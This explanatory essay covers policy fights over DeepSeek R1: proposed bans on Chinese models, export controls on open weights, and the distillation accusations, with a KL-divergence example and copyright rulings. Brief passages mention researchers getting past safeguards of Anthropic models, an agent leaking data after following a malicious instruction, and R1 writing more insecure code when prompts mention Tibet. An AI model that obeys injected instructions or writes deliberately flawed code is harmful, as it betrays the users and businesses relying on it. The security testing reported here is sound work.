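Within days of R1's release, politicians had proposed restricting the models themselves. On 29 January 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) quotes him as saying that every dollar and gigabyte of data that went into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States".

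The bill would have prohibited importing Chinese AI technology and intellectual property and exporting American AI to China. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* pointed out that knowingly downloading a model could count as an import. TechSpot explained that the penalties came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An individual could face up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. According to Futurism, a company could be fined up to $100 million. It could also lose its federal contracts and grants.

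Critics objected that the bill would hurt American research most. The Hill's opinion article *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall* (2025) argued that the bill would stop American developers from even studying DeepSeek's models. The ban on exports would also discourage Americans from publishing their own work, since nobody can keep published work from reaching China. Congress has not passed the bill.

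OpenAI made a narrower proposal in a March 2025 letter to the White House, which also asked the government to protect its right to train on copyrighted material. OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that the US and its closest allies ban Chinese-produced equipment and models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. A spokesperson then softened the request considerably, saying that OpenAI did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek's, but wanted the US to sell more chips to countries whose data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

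### Hosted apps and downloaded weights

OpenAI's privacy argument makes sense for DeepSeek's app but much less for its weights. The app sends users' questions to DeepSeek, whose privacy policy said it kept such data on servers in China, where the authorities can demand data from companies. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories open to anyone on the internet. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app the same week, and Texas and New York soon removed it from government devices.

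People who use Microsoft's copy of R1 send their questions to Microsoft. A company that runs R1 on its own computers doesn't send them to anyone, because it chooses the software that runs the weights. The main exception is a model that its owner connects to the internet as an agent, which could send information out by mistake or by following a malicious instruction.

Running a model locally does not change what it learned in training. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked a downloaded copy of R1 to write many short programs, and about 19% of them had serious security flaws. The share rose to about 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had no bearing on the code. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. A promise to keep data in the country does not address such flaws,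 but a business can deal with them by testing the code, as it should with any model.

### Restrictions on models in 2026

The US government first used export controls against a leading model on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. It did so after Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. In a Techdirt post tagged *export controls*, Masnick complained that the government had given Anthropic no due process, and noted that Amodei had published his own proposals for regulation only days earlier.

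Anthropic could obey within hours because its models were closed. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and the lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. The US could probably stop American cloud companies from offering Kimi K3 and large businesses from using it, but it could not remove the copies people already had.

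Kimi K3's release that July nevertheless revived talk of a ban. Dellinger (2026) reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Ball, by then at OpenAI, said open development made AI "ungovernable". But Ball added that he might accept open weights for models as risky as K3, and was surprised mainly that the Chinese government did. Bode predicted that a ban on the strongest Chinese models would soon spread to open models from other countries and to models that run on people's own devices. He offered no evidence for this beyond the industry's interest in it. Masnick called the arguments nearly identical to those against TikTok in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

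The TikTok comparison supports Techdirt's position more than either writer noticed. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, it relied on the government's concern about the data that the app collected from Americans. A downloaded model collects no such data, so a ban on weights would need another justification, such as security flaws or misuse. Masnick's summary of the ruling, that the government need only say "national security" to ban any technology, is therefore too broad. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for a ruling.

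## OpenAI's distillation complaint, January 2025 to late 2026

### How distillation works

Within ten days of R1's release, OpenAI objected that DeepSeek might have trained the model on answers from OpenAI's own models, which would be distillation without permission.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A developer who runs the teacher can record all these probabilities and train the student to match them. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token:

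KL divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Suppose the next word can only be "four", "five" or "six". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.184

The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. Training pushes this number towards zero, which it reaches when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

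A customer of a closed model usually gets only the finished text. If the teacher writes "four", the student's loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and training makes the student more likely to write "four" next time. That one example doesn't show how the teacher rated "five" against "six". Over many examples, the teacher writes "four" 70% of the time, "five" 20% and "six" 10%, and the student's average loss is about 0.986. Of this, 0.802 comes from the teacher's own randomness, which no student can remove, and the other 0.184 is the KL divergence again. Text alone can teach the student the same probabilities, but it takes many more examples, which is why companies that complain of distillation count conversations.

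### The experiment in the R1 paper

DeepSeek's researchers measured how much a student model can gain in this way. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and science. They trained the other to imitate 800,000 examples produced with R1, without any reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

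| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by a wide margin on the harder mathematics and the programming. The researchers concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve a small model, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The low cost also depends on someone having already paid to develop the teacher model. DeepSeek had done so in this experiment, but OpenAI suspected that one of its own models had been the teacher for R1 itself.

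### The accusation and the evidence

On 28 January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* quotes his explanation, in which a student model queries its parent millions of times until it can mimic the parent's reasoning. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's output without authorisation. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had "some evidence" of distillation.

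None of them published any. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give details about DeepSeek. The company's spokesperson said more generally that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distil American models, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had closed accounts they caught doing so. Nolan noted that OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

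The accusation mattered to R1's reputation whether or not distillation was wrong. If DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's answers, it had not matched o1 independently, and its $5.6 million figure left out the cost of developing the model it learned from, as well as that of earlier research. Writing at the time in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, Mowshowitz found the complaint very funny and doubted that OpenAI could do anything about it, but he treated whether it was true as a separate question.

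There are technical reasons to doubt that R1 learned to reason from OpenAI's models. According to Princeton CITP, the complaint was about a massive set of answers from GPT-4o, which does not reason in long written steps. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and R1 solved 79.8%, so imitation of GPT-4o cannot explain R1's mathematical ability. o1 would have been a much better model to imitate, but OpenAI hid its full reasoning from users. Nolan thought the step-by-step answers o1 did show might have been enough to help.

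OpenAI's answers could more easily have taught DeepSeek's models how to respond helpfully to ordinary requests. Companies pay people to rate a model's answers, and another model trained on those answers gets the benefit of that work for free. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that start-ups and academics very commonly trained on the output of models like ChatGPT, and that he would not be surprised if DeepSeek had done the same.

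### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek replied in detail in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. But Guo and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that they had pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have picked up some of those models' knowledge without DeepSeek sending them any questions. Those answers could also explain why V3 sometimes told users it was ChatGPT.

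The researchers supported their answer with a test on a small mathematics model. Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI first gave the public access to o1, so it could not have been trained on o1's output. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The method therefore works without a reasoning model to copy. But 22.3% is far below R1's score, and success with one model does not prove how DeepSeek trained another.

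Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who peer-reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it had not needed any.

DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can settle the matter. Its denial covered only reasoning examples, but R1 also learned from examples of ordinary writing. R1's reasoning was probably DeepSeek's own work, though OpenAI's text probably contributed something to the model it was built on.

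### Masnick's reaction

Many people found the complaint hypocritical. Masnick wrote on Bluesky that OpenAI could not make this argument without looking "very, very silly", and the technology critic Ed Zitron described OpenAI as a company built on "stealing literally the entire internet". Tangermann quoted both in *OpenAI Says DeepSeek Used Its Work Without Permission to Create an AI*. The privacy group EPIC objected in its essay *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* that OpenAI had collected personal information from the web without consent.

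Masnick agrees with Zitron about OpenAI but has a different view of training. Zitron thinks OpenAI stole its training data. Techdirt has argued for years that training on published work is lawful, so Masnick can only accuse OpenAI of inconsistency, a charge that doesn't depend on either company having stolen anything.

Techdirt stated this view most fully in *The NY Times Lawsuit Against OpenAI Would Open Up The NY Times*, published in December 2023 after the newspaper sued OpenAI for training on its articles. Techdirt called it a "false belief" that reading, by a human or a machine, implicates copyright. It also explained why the newspaper's strongest exhibit, in which GPT-4 reproduced articles almost word for word, was weaker evidence than it seemed. The newspaper had given the model an article's web address, headline and first seven and a half paragraphs and asked it to continue, which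 left few likely continuations other than the original.

The same post accused the newspaper of a double standard, since its reporters read other outlets' stories before writing their own. It also warned that compulsory payments would favour the few AI companies able to afford them. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), published a month after OpenAI's complaint, opposed licences for training on similar grounds and compared them to needing permission to read a webpage. A rule against learning from a chatbot's answers would similarly protect the largest companies, so Techdirt's position on OpenAI and DeepSeek is fairly coherent.

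Techdirt sometimes overstates the law. In the November 2024 post *Judge*, Masnick called the copyright suits against AI companies "absolute garbage" and welcomed the dismissal of one that the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet had brought against OpenAI. But the two sites had sued only over the removal of copyright notices from their articles, and the judge did not rule on whether training infringes copyright. She found that the sites had shown no injury the court could remedy, and left open whether another law might give them a claim for unpaid use.

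### Copyright and contract

If OpenAI had sued DeepSeek for copyright infringement, its case would have been weaker than The New York Times's case against OpenAI. The Times owns the copyright in its articles, but OpenAI probably owns none in ChatGPT's answers, because American copyright requires a human author and OpenAI's terms of service give the customer whatever rights exist.

Those terms also prohibit customers from using the answers to build competing models, so breach of contract is the more natural claim. But Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, called the terms "likely unenforceable" in Business Insider's *OpenAI Has Little Legal Recourse Against DeepSeek, Tech Law Experts Say* (2025). He said that DeepSeek had taken nothing in which OpenAI held copyright, and that courts generally refuse to enforce a promise not to compete unless it is backed by an intellectual property right.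 Lemley had until recently defended Meta in a copyright case over AI training, but his point here is about contracts. OpenAI can still close accounts without going to court.

OpenAI's best reply to Masnick is that anyone may read a published webpage, while customers of a private service have agreed to its conditions. A company could consistently believe that copyright law permits training on published text and that customers should follow the terms they accepted. However, websites have terms of service too, and 404 Media pointed out that OpenAI had collected data in violation of some of them. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, although YouTube's rules restrict such use. This makes the argument much harder for OpenAI to make, even if another company could make it honestly.

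In its March 2025 letter to the White House, which also proposed a ban on some Chinese models, OpenAI repeated its argument that training is fair use because its models learn patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public. It warned that the United States would lose the AI race if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American developers could not. A student model also learns patterns from its teacher's answers, so if OpenAI's argument makes its own training lawful, it is at least as good a defence of DeepSeek's.

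American courts have only partly accepted this argument. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, analysed the two most important rulings for a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 and called the question novel (Lee 2025). Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had proposed banning Chinese AI that January and now wanted to examine American companies' use of copyrighted books. Both rulings had come in June from federal trial judges in California. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since AI could flood the market with competing works.

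Both judges treated training as copying that needed a justification, whereas Techdirt argues that machine reading does not implicate copyright at all. Their rulings still gave AI companies much of the result Techdirt wanted. Techdirt's *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) continues the argument by comparing AI training to search engines, which courts have allowed to copy webpages to index them.

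A February 2025 ruling in Delaware is closer to the facts of distillation. The start-up Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence, largely because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw, and Ross appealed. OpenAI might want to use that reasoning against DeepSeek, but it would first need a copyright in its answers, and the newspapers suing OpenAI could use the same reasoning against it.

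### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI gave more detail in February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It said people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, partly by sending requests through other companies' services to hide where they came from. It also said DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect answers from American models automatically.

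The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as DSHR's Blog (2026) recounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, which would explain the fake accounts.

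DeepSeek's share was therefore about 1% of the total, and less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that its researchers had used to distil R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek may have benefited more than its share suggests, because Anthropic said that it had also asked Claude to grade answers. Grades can guide reinforcement learning, and may be more useful than additional answers to imitate. Still, the figures suggest that Claude was a minor source for DeepSeek and a much larger one for MiniMax. They come from Anthropic's records of its own service, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for R1.

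On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

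The Chinese officials were right that distillation is standard. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, testified in a California court that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's, he answered "Partly", DSHR's Blog reports. But the officials' defence does not cover fake accounts. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) objects that the American laboratories have blurred this difference themselves by using "distillation", the name of a general training method, for the narrower problem of people getting around the restrictions on their paid interfaces.

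The newer evidence gives OpenAI and Anthropic a better complaint on that narrower problem than OpenAI had in January 2025. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names is deceiving its supplier, and people can object to that without accepting a broad theory of copyright. The government may also have security reasons to stop a rival country from copying American models, and those reasons don't depend on how OpenAI treated authors. But in its January 2025 statement, OpenAI asked for help against "adversaries and competitors", and the security argument applies only to adversaries.

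The mockery still applies when AI companies object to the training itself. Anthropic made its accusation five months after it agreed to pay authors because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books, so it was in no better position than OpenAI to say that developers must ask permission before learning from other people's work.

In July 2026, Masnick predicted that distilled models will stay some way behind the models they were trained to imitate, which should somewhat reassure the American companies. They have more to fear from a laboratory that catches up through distillation and then makes further progress with its own reinforcement learning, as R1 suggests DeepSeek can.
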